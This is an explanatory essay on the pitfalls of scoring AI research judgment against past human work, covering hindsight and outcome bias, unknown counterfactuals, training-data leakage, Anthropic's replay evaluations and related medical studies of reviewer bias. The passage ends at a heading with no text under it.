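# Hindsight and ground truth problems in scoring AI research judgment against past human work

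## What it means to score research judgment against past work

Research judgment, which many writers call research taste, is skill at choosing what to investigate or try next before anyone knows the result. Evaluators often use finished human projects to measure it in an AI system. They go back to a decision point, a moment when someone had to choose, show the system only what people knew then, and compare its choice with what the researchers did or later found. Such a test is a replay evaluation. Most of the systems tested are language models, programs that developers train on large bodies of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and propose plans. The answer key is whatever the evaluator treats as the correct answer, and a key that comes from a human record is imperfect.

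For example, suppose a researcher is training a model, and every few hours the error jumps and the program stops. She suspects that the learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each step, is too high. She lowers it and restarts the run (choice A). Two days later the run fails again. She then searches the training data, finds some corrupted files and removes them (choice B), and within a day the run is stable. Months later, an evaluator cuts off the record of her work just before A and asks a language model what to do next. The language model proposes rerunning the last stretch before a crash with the same data on different machines (choice C). If the crash happens again at the same place, the machines are probably not the cause.

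It is unclear how the evaluator should score C, which is neither what the researcher did nor what solved her problem. Nobody ran C, so the evaluator doesn't know whether it would have been a better first move than A or would have wasted an afternoon on hardware that was working.

### Why laboratories want to measure it

The AI company Anthropic already publishes this general kind of score, based on replayed sessions of its own researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions, so a model's skill at those decisions bears on whether it could eventually run an investigation alone. The company reported in 2026 that its Claude models could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still fell well short in choosing goals. Anthropic treats that shortfall as the gap between present systems and one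 that could design its own successor.

If safety researchers are to hand part of their work to AI systems, they also need to know whether those systems can tell a promising project from a poor one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that a poor initial direction can waste a great deal of time and resources. Running experiments faster does not make up for a poor direction. The essay *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes between the number of experiments, the insight a researcher draws from each one, and the quality of the exploration itself. In the example, faster machines would have revealed A's failure sooner, but only a different choice would have avoided it.

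### What can serve as the answer key

Let *s* be the state at the decision point, which includes the logs, the code, the earlier results and whatever else the researcher knew. Let *h* = A be the human's action and *m* = C the model's. For any action *a*, let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow from taking *a* in state *s*. Y can count the working days until the run is stable, so lower is better. The record gives Y(A) = 3 (two lost days plus one more for B), but no other value of Y from state *s*.

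The simplest answer key is the human's choice, and the model gets credit whenever *m* = *h*. The record always contains that choice, and using it requires no interpretation. But agreement indicates good judgment only where the human chose well. In this case, a model that repeated A would get full marks for a move that lost two days.

Scoring against the eventual solution, B, has the advantage that B worked, but the researcher came to B after A had failed, with that failure as evidence. A model that names B from *s* may have judged well, guessed, or already seen the answer.

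When the later outcome is the answer key, the evaluator judges the model's action by its results rather than by comparing it with a target action. The results might be how many days went by, whether a finding held up, or whether a patient recovered. This is closest to what people care about. It works well for predictions, because the answer to a question such as "will A fix the run?" doesn't depend on the model's reply. But if the model chooses an action that nobody took, the evaluator has no outcome to look up.

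The remaining option is to show *s* to experienced researchers and ask them to rate A, B and C. Baig and colleagues argue that expert opinion is the only ground truth available for the tasks that are hardest to verify, but they acknowledge that experts often disagree.

| Answer key | Model proposes A | Model proposes B | Model proposes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's choice | Full credit | None | None |
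| Eventual solution | None | Full credit | None, unless the scorer accepts a step toward B |
| Later outcome | 3 days | Perhaps 1 day | Unknown |
| Expert opinion | Panel's rating | Panel's rating | Panel's rating |

Free-text proposals seldom match an answer key word for word, so someone has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Evaluators often give this job to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. Judge models make systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's scores as ground truth or correct them only roughly. Unless the judge model has an answer key to apply, its scores reflect its own assessment instead of the experts'.

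### Judging with hindsight

Suppose the log from before A contains forty warnings, one of which mentions an unreadable file. A judge who knows what happened later notices that warning at once and thinks A was careless, but for the researcher it was one of forty. The judge is showing hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines this as the belief that an event is more predictable once one knows of it than it was beforehand. On this account, learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the rest dormant. People then form a causal story, often with a single cause, and the bias is stronger when the story is better. Debugging lends itself to very good stories of this kind, such as that the run failed because the files were corrupt.

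Hindsight is useful for deciding what to do next, so the researcher should check her files before the next run. According to Roese and Vohs, the mistake is using later knowledge to judge the skill of someone who did not have it. Evaluators who ask researchers to label their own old decisions run a further risk, because people also misremember what they predicted.

Outcome bias is a separate error from hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, use the term for letting an outcome affect one's rating of a decision when it has no bearing on how good the decision really was. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, illustrate the difference with a risky operation in which the patient dies. Hindsight bias leads an observer to exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, while outcome bias leads an observer to think worse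 of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died.

In the training example, a judge with hindsight bias says anyone could have seen that the data were at fault. A judge with outcome bias may grant that A had a 60 percent chance of working and was the best available option, and still mark it down because it took two days and failed. Telling judges the true odds would therefore deal with hindsight bias but not outcome bias, while hiding the outcome deals with both. When judges know the outcome, a comparison between A and C is biased toward the model, because they can see the time lost on A but not any time that C would have lost, since nobody tried it. If A had worked, the comparison would probably be biased against the model.

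Outcomes are sometimes relevant, though. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the decision-maker knew much that the judge cannot see, a bad result is at least weak evidence of a bad decision, and the judge may have nothing better to go on. Research logs omit much of what the researcher knew. For example, she may have met the same failure a month earlier and traced it to the learning rate. The *s* that an evaluator reconstructs from the files would then lack information she had, and A would be a better choice than it appears.

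### Several valid paths

A key with one answer credits only one action in *s*, even when several are reasonable. Lowering the learning rate is a common response to sudden jumps in error, checking the data is just as sensible, and some engineers would want to rule out the hardware first. An evaluator who accepts only B marks two of these proposals wrong, so the score understates the judgment of any system that would have solved the problem another way.

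Baron and Hershey asked people to rate decisions on a scale that allowed for this. One grade was for a decision that was correct although the opposite would have been reasonable too, and another was for a decision no better or worse than its opposite. A replay evaluation can similarly accept a set of answers or give partial credit. Deciding how generous to be is difficult, because a test that accepts every plausible suggestion no longer separates good judgment from fluent writing.

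Whether a path is valid depends only on *s*, so C can be a sound proposal and still fail, and a foolish proposal can work by chance.

### Unknown counterfactuals

An evaluator would most like to know Y(h) − Y(m), the number of days the researcher would have saved by following the model. This number depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened had someone chosen differently. The record shows the number only when the model makes the same choice as the human, and then it is always zero. More generally, nobody can observe the results of two different treatments on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of one relative to the other. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

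Even Y(B) is missing, although B is the choice that worked. The researcher tried B two days later, in a state that A had already changed. To apply her result to *s*, an evaluator needs two assumptions, which Holland names temporal stability (the timing of the treatment does not affect the response) and causal transience (an earlier treatment leaves no lasting effect on the unit). Both are plausible for a light switch but much less so here. If the researcher kept the lower learning rate when she removed the files, the run may have needed both changes, and B alone on the first day might have failed, so the table gives only "perhaps 1 day" for B.

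Y(C) is even harder to determine, because C is a test that doesn't fix the problem, so its usefulness depends on what someone does with the result. If the crash repeats, one engineer would trace it to the corrupted files by evening, while another would spend a week adjusting settings. Y(C) has no definite value until the evaluator specifies who continues the work after C.

Holland also describes a statistical way around the problem, which is to assign treatments to many units at random and compare average outcomes rather than study a single case. Researchers do not choose experiments at random, however. They lower the learning rate when they think it is at fault, so the average result of lowering it in past records partly reflects the situations in which they did so.

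### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the system under test has access to the answer, whether through training data, search or the test materials. If the researcher published an account of her failed run and a developer trained a model on it, the model can name B without exercising any judgment. Evaluators usually try to prevent leakage by using only projects that finished and became public after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material that should be in its training data.

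Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace the risk to text written between the date at which the test places the model and the model's training cutoff. They separate answer leakage, in which the model has memorised the outcome, from evidence leakage, in which it has learned later information that correlates with the outcome. Evidence leakage can occur even if nobody wrote about this particular run. For example, other users of the same dataset may have complained online about corrupted files, and a model trained on those complaints will lean toward B for reasons the researcher could not have had.

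A partial leak is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as an honest one moved some fraction *w* of the way toward the truth. If the score is the squared error, the leaked forecast's error is (1 − w)² times the honest forecast's. Suppose a model judging honestly from *s* would give a probability of 0.4 that the data are at fault, and they are. Its squared error would be 0.6² = 0.36. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the truth, to 0.7, and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

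A model may have been trained on text from after its stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model, a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The reliable date is often the earlier of the two, so an evaluator who relies on it can overlook months of later training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users where answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee what a model has or hasn't been trained on. If the model can search the web, a search restricted by date may still return pages that were edited later, in an order that reflects what later turned out to matter.

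The choice of test questions can also give answers away. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller could not yet grade it. Decision points can give similar hints. If an evaluator collects only moments when the human went wrong, a model that notices the pattern can rule out A, the obvious choice, without any view about learning rates.

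## Anthropic's replay of research sessions that went off course

The failing training run resembles a real evaluation in *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic replays sessions where its own researchers took a wrong turn and asks whether a Claude model would have chosen a better next step. The essay also reports tests of execution, including one in which a model rewrites a small training program to run as fast as possible. The average speedup on that test rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test gives little information about research judgment because Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance.

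The replay is the essay's most direct evidence for the possibility that research taste is one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. Anthropic also considers the possibility that Claude never develops good taste, in which case people would go on setting the direction while models did the rest.

### How the test works

1. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, on an open-ended problem, such as repeated crashes in a training run or a model's low benchmark score.
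2. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour, a direction that sent the session sideways before it got back on track. This gave 129 moments.
3. It showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next.
4. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better next step.
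5. A model's score is the share of moments at which the judge preferred its suggestion.

In the training example, the detour is A, lowering the learning rate. If the model proposes C, rerunning the last stretch on other machines, the judge compares C with A after reading that A failed and that removing the corrupted files worked. The model does not have to name B or match anyone's wording, so a sound idea that the researcher never considered can be rated above A, which is an advantage over scoring by agreement. However, the result depends entirely on the judge, which has read what followed from A but can only estimate what would have followed from C.

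How a session ended also determines what counts as a detour. Before A failed, nothing marked it as a wrong turn. Some of the 129 choices may have been careless and others sensible but unsuccessful, and the essay does not separate the two.

### The scores and the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51 percent of the 129 moments (about 66). Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, did so in 64 percent (about 83). Anthropic plots seven other models in a bar chart (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) but discusses only those two scores in the text.

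The chart also has a line for what Anthropic calls the practical ceiling. To set it, a model read the whole session, including the ending, and wrote an "ideal" answer. This deliberate leakage shows how high the judge will score an answer written with full knowledge of the session. However, the gap between a model's score and the ceiling reflects information the model could not have had as well as any flaws in its judgment, so even a model with perfect judgment might fall short. In the training example, the ideal answer would be to remove the corrupted files at once, although the only sign of them in the log was one warning among forty.

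Anthropic warns that its result "isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement", because it picked moments where the human's choice had room for improvement. It describes these moments as realistic, difficult situations in which the human's choice serves as a yardstick for comparing models over time, and it calls the models' improvement an early signal. People who repeat the numbers can easily leave out the warning. The blogger desty, for instance, wrote that a model's choice beat a human's 51 and 64 percent of the time "on real research sessions", without mentioning in that passage how Anthropic chose the moments.

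### Comparing one model with another

Anthropic's case for using the test to track progress is reasonable, because each model is scored on the same moments against the same human choices. If a flaw in the test adds ten points to every model's score, the difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is still 13 points.

Chance could account for some of that difference, since there were only 129 moments. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For *p* = 0.64 and *n* = 129, this is about 4.2 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 56 to 72 percent. The interval for Opus 4.5 is roughly 42 to 60 percent.

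The intervals overlap, but both models faced the same moments, so the uncertainty in the comparison depends on how often the judge's verdict differed between them. Anthropic does not give the moment-by-moment verdicts. Mythos Preview won about 17 more moments than Opus 4.5. If the two models' results were unrelated, the verdicts would differ at about 64 moments, and the standard error of the net difference would be about √64 = 8 moments, making the lead 2.1 standard errors. If the verdicts differed at only 35 moments, 26 in favour of Mythos Preview and 9 in favour of Opus 4.5, the lead would be 2.9 standard errors. The improvement is probably real, but in the unrelated case its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 25 percentage points. If several moments came from the same project, they would not be independent, and the uncertainty would be larger still.

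A flaw that affects the models unequally would not cancel out when they are compared. The essay does not name the models that took part in the original sessions, but Opus 4.5 may well have been the assistant in some of the earlier ones. If so, it either contributed to the researcher's mistakes in those sessions or failed to prevent them. By selecting detours, Anthropic would then also be selecting moments when Opus 4.5 had done badly, which would give later models an advantage over it even if their judgment were no better.

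Leakage could have a similar effect. Opus 4.5 came out before any of the sessions took place and Mythos Preview came out after them, so Mythos Preview's training data could include public material from those months, such as a report of the software bug a researcher was investigating. The sessions are private, and the essay does not say whether Anthropic used any of them in training.

### Choosing moments by the human's mistake

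Selecting moments where the human made a mistake would favour the model even if the judge were perfect. Suppose a researcher and a model each make a good choice at 70 percent of all moments, independently of each other. A fair judge, who does not know the ending, always prefers a good choice to a poor one and picks at random when the two are equally good. Across all moments, the model wins half the time, as it should.

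Suppose the comparison includes only the moments when the researcher chose poorly. The model chooses well at 70 percent of these and wins all of those. At the other 30 percent, both choose poorly, and the model wins half. It scores 70 + 15 = 85 percent, although it is no better than the researcher.

The moments where researchers go wrong are probably harder than average, so a model would make good choices less often there too, and 64 percent may not be as low as that standard suggests. Under the same simple rules, a model that made a good choice at 28 percent of the detours would score 64 percent. A model could therefore score above one half on such a set whether it is better than the researchers, as good as they are, or worse.

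The same essay gives a simpler example of this selection. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that an automated Claude review would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Its engineers had missed every one of these bugs, since otherwise there would have been no incident. The result is good evidence that automated review adds something to human review, but it does not show that Claude is the better reviewer, because the set leaves out all the bugs that people caught.

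### What the two sets imply together

Anthropic repeated the next-step test on a second set of 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong. It describes this as a check on judge bias. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Selection works against the model here. In the example with two equally skilled choosers, the model can never do better than a tie when the researcher has chosen well, and its score would be 35 percent. Neither set on its own represents ordinary research, but together they allow an estimate. Let *q* be the share of all decision points that are detours, and suppose the rest are strong moves. The win rate W of Mythos Preview over all moments is then

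W = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.44q.

Setting W to 0.50 gives q = 0.30/0.44, or about 68 percent. Mythos Preview would match the researchers, winning half the comparisons, only if the researchers took a detour at about two of every three decision points. For Opus 4.5, with 0.51 in place of 0.64, the detour rate would have to be about 97 percent.

| Share of moments that are detours | Mythos Preview's overall win rate | Opus 4.5's overall win rate |
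|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 23% |
| 25% | 31% | 28% |
| 50% | 42% | 36% |
| 68% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 60% | 48% |

Anthropic does not publish *q*. Experienced researchers seem unlikely to go off course at two thirds of their decisions, so on these figures Mythos Preview would probably have lost most comparisons on a random sample of moments. The table also shows that the improvement from one model to the next shrinks when detours are rare. If detours make up 10 percent of moments, the 13-point improvement on detours becomes about one point overall, assuming both models score the same on the strong moves.

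That proviso is one of several assumptions. Another is that Anthropic's single approximate figure for "the models" on the second set applies to Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview actually won 30 percent of those moments, its break-even share would fall to about 59 percent.

The formula also omits moments of middling quality, where the human's move was neither a detour nor especially strong. If 20 percent of moments were detours, 40 percent strong and 40 percent middling, Mythos Preview would have to win 73 percent of the middling ones to win half of all comparisons. That is higher than its win rate on the detours. But if most moments are middling, we can infer little about the overall rate from the two published figures.

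The 129 and 127 moments may also not be typical of their kinds. An evaluator who looks for detours tends to find the glaring ones, and a model should improve on a glaring mistake more easily than on a slight one. If so, 64 percent would be too high for detours in general.

Both figures have sampling error. For 20 percent of 127 moments, the 95 percent interval is about 13 to 27 percent. With the uncertainty in both sets included, the break-even share is between about 56 and 84 percent.

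Finally, a win rate counts every comparison equally. Avoiding a two-day detour matters more than choosing the slightly better of two good moves, so a model could save time overall while winning fewer than half the comparisons. Such a model could also be useful as an adviser, since a researcher can ignore a poor suggestion. The calculation is relevant to whether the model could replace the researcher's judgment at every step, which is closer to the question Anthropic's essay raises.

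### What the judge knows

The right value of *q* would correct for how the moments were selected, because selection only changes how often each kind of moment appears. It would not correct for hindsight, which changes the judge's verdicts on the moments.

Hindsight tends to favour the model on the detours, where the judge may also give extra credit to a suggestion that happens to point toward the eventual solution. On the strong moves, hindsight tends to favour the human. For example, if a different researcher had checked the data first and found the corrupted files within the hour, a proposal to test the machines would look like a waste of time, although it might have been just as sensible beforehand.

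| Influence on the result | Model's score on the 129 detours | Model's score on the 127 strong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing moments by the quality of the human's move | Raises it | Lowers it |
| The judge knows how the session ended | Probably raises it | Probably lowers it |
| The judge prefers answers written by an AI | Raises it | Raises it |

Of the influences in the table, only a preference for AI answers would raise both scores, so the low score on the strong moves is evidence against a large preference. Suppose the judge picks the AI's answer regardless of merit at a fixed share *b* of moments. The model would then score at least *b* on the strong moves, so *b* can be no more than about 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, the model would still win (0.64 − 0.20)/0.80 = 55 percent of the detours that the judge decided on merit. The check is less informative about a preference that affects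 only close calls, because close calls may be more common among the detours.

The two scores, however, do not show whether the judge had hindsight bias. Anthropic found a high score on the detours and a low one on the strong moves. A judge with severe hindsight bias would produce this pattern, but so would a judge with none, through selection alone.

Hindsight can also lower the model's overall win rate. Suppose that knowing the ending raises Mythos Preview's score on the detours by ten points, to 64 percent, and lowers its score on the strong moves by ten points, to 20 percent. Without that knowledge, the scores would be 54 and 30 percent. If detours made up 20 percent of all moments, the overall win rate would then rise from 29 to 35 percent, because hindsight had favored the human at most moments. If they made up 80 percent, it would fall from 55 to 49 percent. As measures of the model's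 choices, the 64 percent on the detours is probably too high and the 20 percent on the strong moves is probably too low.

Anthropic could measure the effect by having the same judge compare the same pairs of suggestions twice, once with the whole session and once with the record cut at the decision point. A change in the win rate would then come from what the judge had read. The essay reports no such comparison.

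A judge who reads the whole session can also tell which suggestion the researcher followed. Cutting the record hides both the ending and which suggestion is the human's, particularly if the evaluator rewrites both suggestions in the same style. A third condition, in which the judge knows which suggestion is the human's but not how the session ended, would separate the effect of knowing the ending from the effect of knowing whose suggestion is whose.

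Some of the change might also reflect useful information. The ending can reveal facts that were already true at the decision point, such as that the files were corrupt, and a judge without those facts may rate a plausible but mistaken proposal too highly. Experienced researchers who took no part in the sessions could judge a sample of the cut records to check the blind judge model's assessments.

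### Later tests at Anthropic

In its section on AI research, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September, reports a different replay evaluation, CoBench, rather than repeating the next-step test. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's codebase, logs, internal messages and documents from some past time, and has to diagnose the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. A judge model compares the diagnosis with the cause the engineers identified, which is not in the snapshot.

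CoBench scores a model against the eventual solution instead of the human's next move. Hindsight is less of a problem for a diagnosis, because the cause already existed at the time of the snapshot and the judge doesn't have to decide whether anyone acted reasonably. In the training example, a model would get credit for working out that the files were corrupt, whatever it checked first. But this also means CoBench gives less information about how well a model chooses a next step. Its selection of problems is also the opposite of the next-step test's, because it includes only problems the engineers solved. A model that could solve some of the problems they didn't would get no credit for it.

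Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least 85 percent on CoBench. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for an unreleased system called Model 2. Mythos Preview scored higher than Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Removing them put it at a disadvantage, much as choosing sessions that went off course does to the human researchers in the next-step test. In the September run, on a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's staff still found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, and the company suggests that it may have scored lower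 because it tends to run shorter investigations.

Outside testers have seen a similar mix of progress and weakness without relying on human detours. Hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card (*Section 2*) says that the model rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but was weak at judging the quality of ideas. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed Mythos 5 choosing poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task.

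METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic printed in the September card, were similar. The model did especially well where feedback was plentiful and success was clearly measurable, but remained below expert level at the skills METR associates with "researcher judgement". METR's tests are small and use different tasks, so they cannot confirm the break-even calculation. But METR still found a shortfall in a model released five months after Mythos Preview, which makes it harder to read Preview's 64 percent as a sign that models had overtaken Anthropic's researchers. In November, METR (2026) called the next version, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, which leave out much of what people mean by research taste.

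Anthropic has more evidence than it publishes. It gave METR access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers.

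## Physicians reviewing care when they know how the patient fared

Anthropic has not published what its judge model would have preferred without seeing how the sessions ended. Medical researchers have made a similar comparison with human reviewers. Physicians often have to judge whether a colleague's care was reasonable after a patient has come to harm, and an experimenter can change the patient's outcome in an otherwise identical case to see whether their opinion of the care changes.

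### The same care with two different endings

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to review 21 cases of anesthetic complications. The cases covered eight recognised classes of complication, and each had ended in a temporary or permanent injury. For each case, Caplan and colleagues wrote a second version that was identical except that they changed a temporary injury to a plausible permanent one, or the reverse. They divided the original and altered cases at random into two sets and assigned the sets to reviewers who did not know the purpose of the study. Reviewers rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

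The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the ending changed from temporary to permanent injury, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. Ratings were significantly lower for the more severe ending in 15 of the 21 pairs. The other six pairs may have had effects too small to detect, because a single pair would need a difference of roughly 19 points to reach statistical significance if half the reviewers saw each version.

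The researchers rewrote cases in both directions and kept the care identical within each pair, so differences in care cannot explain the result. In real hospital records, by contrast, patients with permanent injuries may well have received worse care on average.

The same experiment on the failed training run would use two logs that are identical through choice A, the lower learning rate. In one log the run recovers, and in the other it crashes again two days later. If evaluators reacted as strongly as the anesthesiologists, approval of A would drop by about 30 points because of an outcome the researcher could not have seen. People may react less strongly to a crashed run than to a permanent injury. Even a weaker bias would not average out in a larger panel, because knowing the outcome shifts most members' ratings in the same direction.

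Every reviewer in the experiment read about an injury of some kind, so the 31-point difference is between two groups that both knew an outcome. The experiment did not measure how the anesthesiologists would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. The ratings also combine hindsight bias and outcome bias, which psychologists already knew how to measure separately.

### Estimating what one would have predicted

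The standard methods for studying hindsight bias come from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's work in 1975. In one experiment, described in LessWrong's entry on hindsight bias, five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four of the groups each learned of a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then said what probability they would have given each of the four endings. According to Baron and Hershey, people who had learned an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who had not.

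Roese and Vohs call this the hypothetical design, because the informed groups answer as if they did not know the outcome. In the memory design, people make a prediction beforehand and try to recall it afterwards. An evaluator who asks outside experts about an old decision is using the hypothetical design, while one who asks researchers about their own old decisions is using the memory design.

In *Hindsight bias: an impediment to accurate probability estimation in clinicopathologic conferences* (1988), Dawson, Arkes and colleagues used the hypothetical design on 160 physicians and trainees. At a clinicopathologic conference, a physician works through a difficult real case in front of colleagues and proposes a diagnosis, and then a pathologist announces the right one. According to Collins, in *Hindsight*, many in the audience leave thinking that the case was easy and the presenter not very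 astute.

At four such conferences, half of the audience estimated the probability of each of five possible diagnoses before hearing the correct one. The other half heard it first and then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing the answer. Only 30 percent of the first group ranked the correct diagnosis highest, compared with 50 percent of the second. Random guessing would have produced 20 percent, so the cases were hard. The people who knew the answer believed they would have done much better than their colleagues did.

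An evaluator who sets a human baseline by asking experts "would you have spotted this?" would make the same mistake. A model that diagnosed 40 percent of these cases correctly would have done better than the physicians actually did, but worse than they said they would have done.

Less experienced physicians showed the bias consistently, while more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but a later one, with more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation. An evaluator therefore can't rely on senior judges to avoid the bias.

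### Rating a decision with the odds in view

Baron and Hershey told people the odds in order to isolate outcome bias. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions, most of them in pairs that differed only in outcome. In one pair, a physician chooses a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher.

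These students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably hid part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it should not, the gap was still 0.75 points.

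The later experiments by Baron and Hershey are closer to the problem of choosing between two decision-makers. In one, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300, and he learns how the gamble would have turned out even if he declines it. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 when it would have won. So the result of an option that nobody took can also distort ratings. If an evaluator ran choice C, the rerun on other machines, and showed judges the result, that second outcome could also sway them.

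In the last experiment, 111 students in a course on decision making imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card was red. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, which is half red, or from a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate tries the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, and unwise after a red one, so the classmate who loses has decided better than the classmate who wins. Yet among students whose classmate won, 13 became more willing to let that person choose again and 1 became less willing. Among those whose classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. An evaluator who compared two models by outcome in this way would have picked the worse one.

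### How large the effects are

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 252 effects from 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*. The average effect was *d* = 0.39 (95 percent interval 0.36 to 0.42), where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't know it would.

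In *The hindsight bias*, an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported a correlation of *r* = 0.17, which they considered small. For groups of equal size, this is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35 (*d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²)), so the two results are closer than they appear. Both analyses found especially large effects in experiments with almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Research decisions have more in common with case histories, for which Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects.

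A small average effect can still change a score. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that hindsight bias might change nobody's decision, or might change the decisions of as many as 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. If a model wins 51 percent of its comparisons with a human, changing 7 percent of the verdicts could reverse the result.

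The effects on ratings of decisions look larger. Aiyer and colleagues found a *d* of 1.10 when the physician chose the operation and 0.77 when the patient did. The anesthesiologists' 31-point shift corresponds to a *d* of at least 0.8, assuming opinions of each case follow a bell curve. Knowing an outcome may change people's view of a decision more than it changes their estimate of the odds. The evidence is thin, though, since the replication used only one medical scenario and the anesthesiologists' ratings may reflect both biases at once.

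### Remedies

Telling people to disregard the outcome is not enough to remove the bias. Participants in the hypothetical design already get that instruction, and they still show the bias when they try to follow it.

One remedy that Roese and Vohs consider consistently effective is to have people explain how things could have turned out otherwise. They describe a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which clinicians read a patient's symptoms, considered competing diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which was correct. Clinicians who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. A judge of the training run could do the same by writing down, before rating A, how a high learning rate or a faulty machine would have produced the same log.

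In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects, although attempts to increase it worked. This result pools remedies of every kind, so it doesn't contradict the clinicians' result, but it is a reason to test a remedy before relying on it.

Thinking of too many alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people thought of either two or ten ways an event might have ended differently. Thinking of two made the real ending seem less predictable, but thinking of ten made it seem more predictable, apparently because people found the task hard and concluded that the alternatives were far-fetched. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three at most. The wording of the alternative also matters. Imagining simply that the run might have survived helps, but a judge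 who thinks "it would have survived if she had checked the files" has found a satisfying cause for the crash, and the crash then seems more predictable than before.

These remedies all target hindsight bias. For outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced the effect by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave their ratings. If the researcher wrote down why she suspected the learning rate, an evaluator could show the judges her note.

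The remaining option is to hide the outcome. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient read the same chest x-ray differently from those who don't. It recommends that people who classify diagnostic mistakes should not learn the outcome, and that an independent panel should assess how clinicians delivered the care. Hiding the outcome is hard in a hospital, where an investigation usually starts because someone came to harm, but much easier with a saved research log.

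### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

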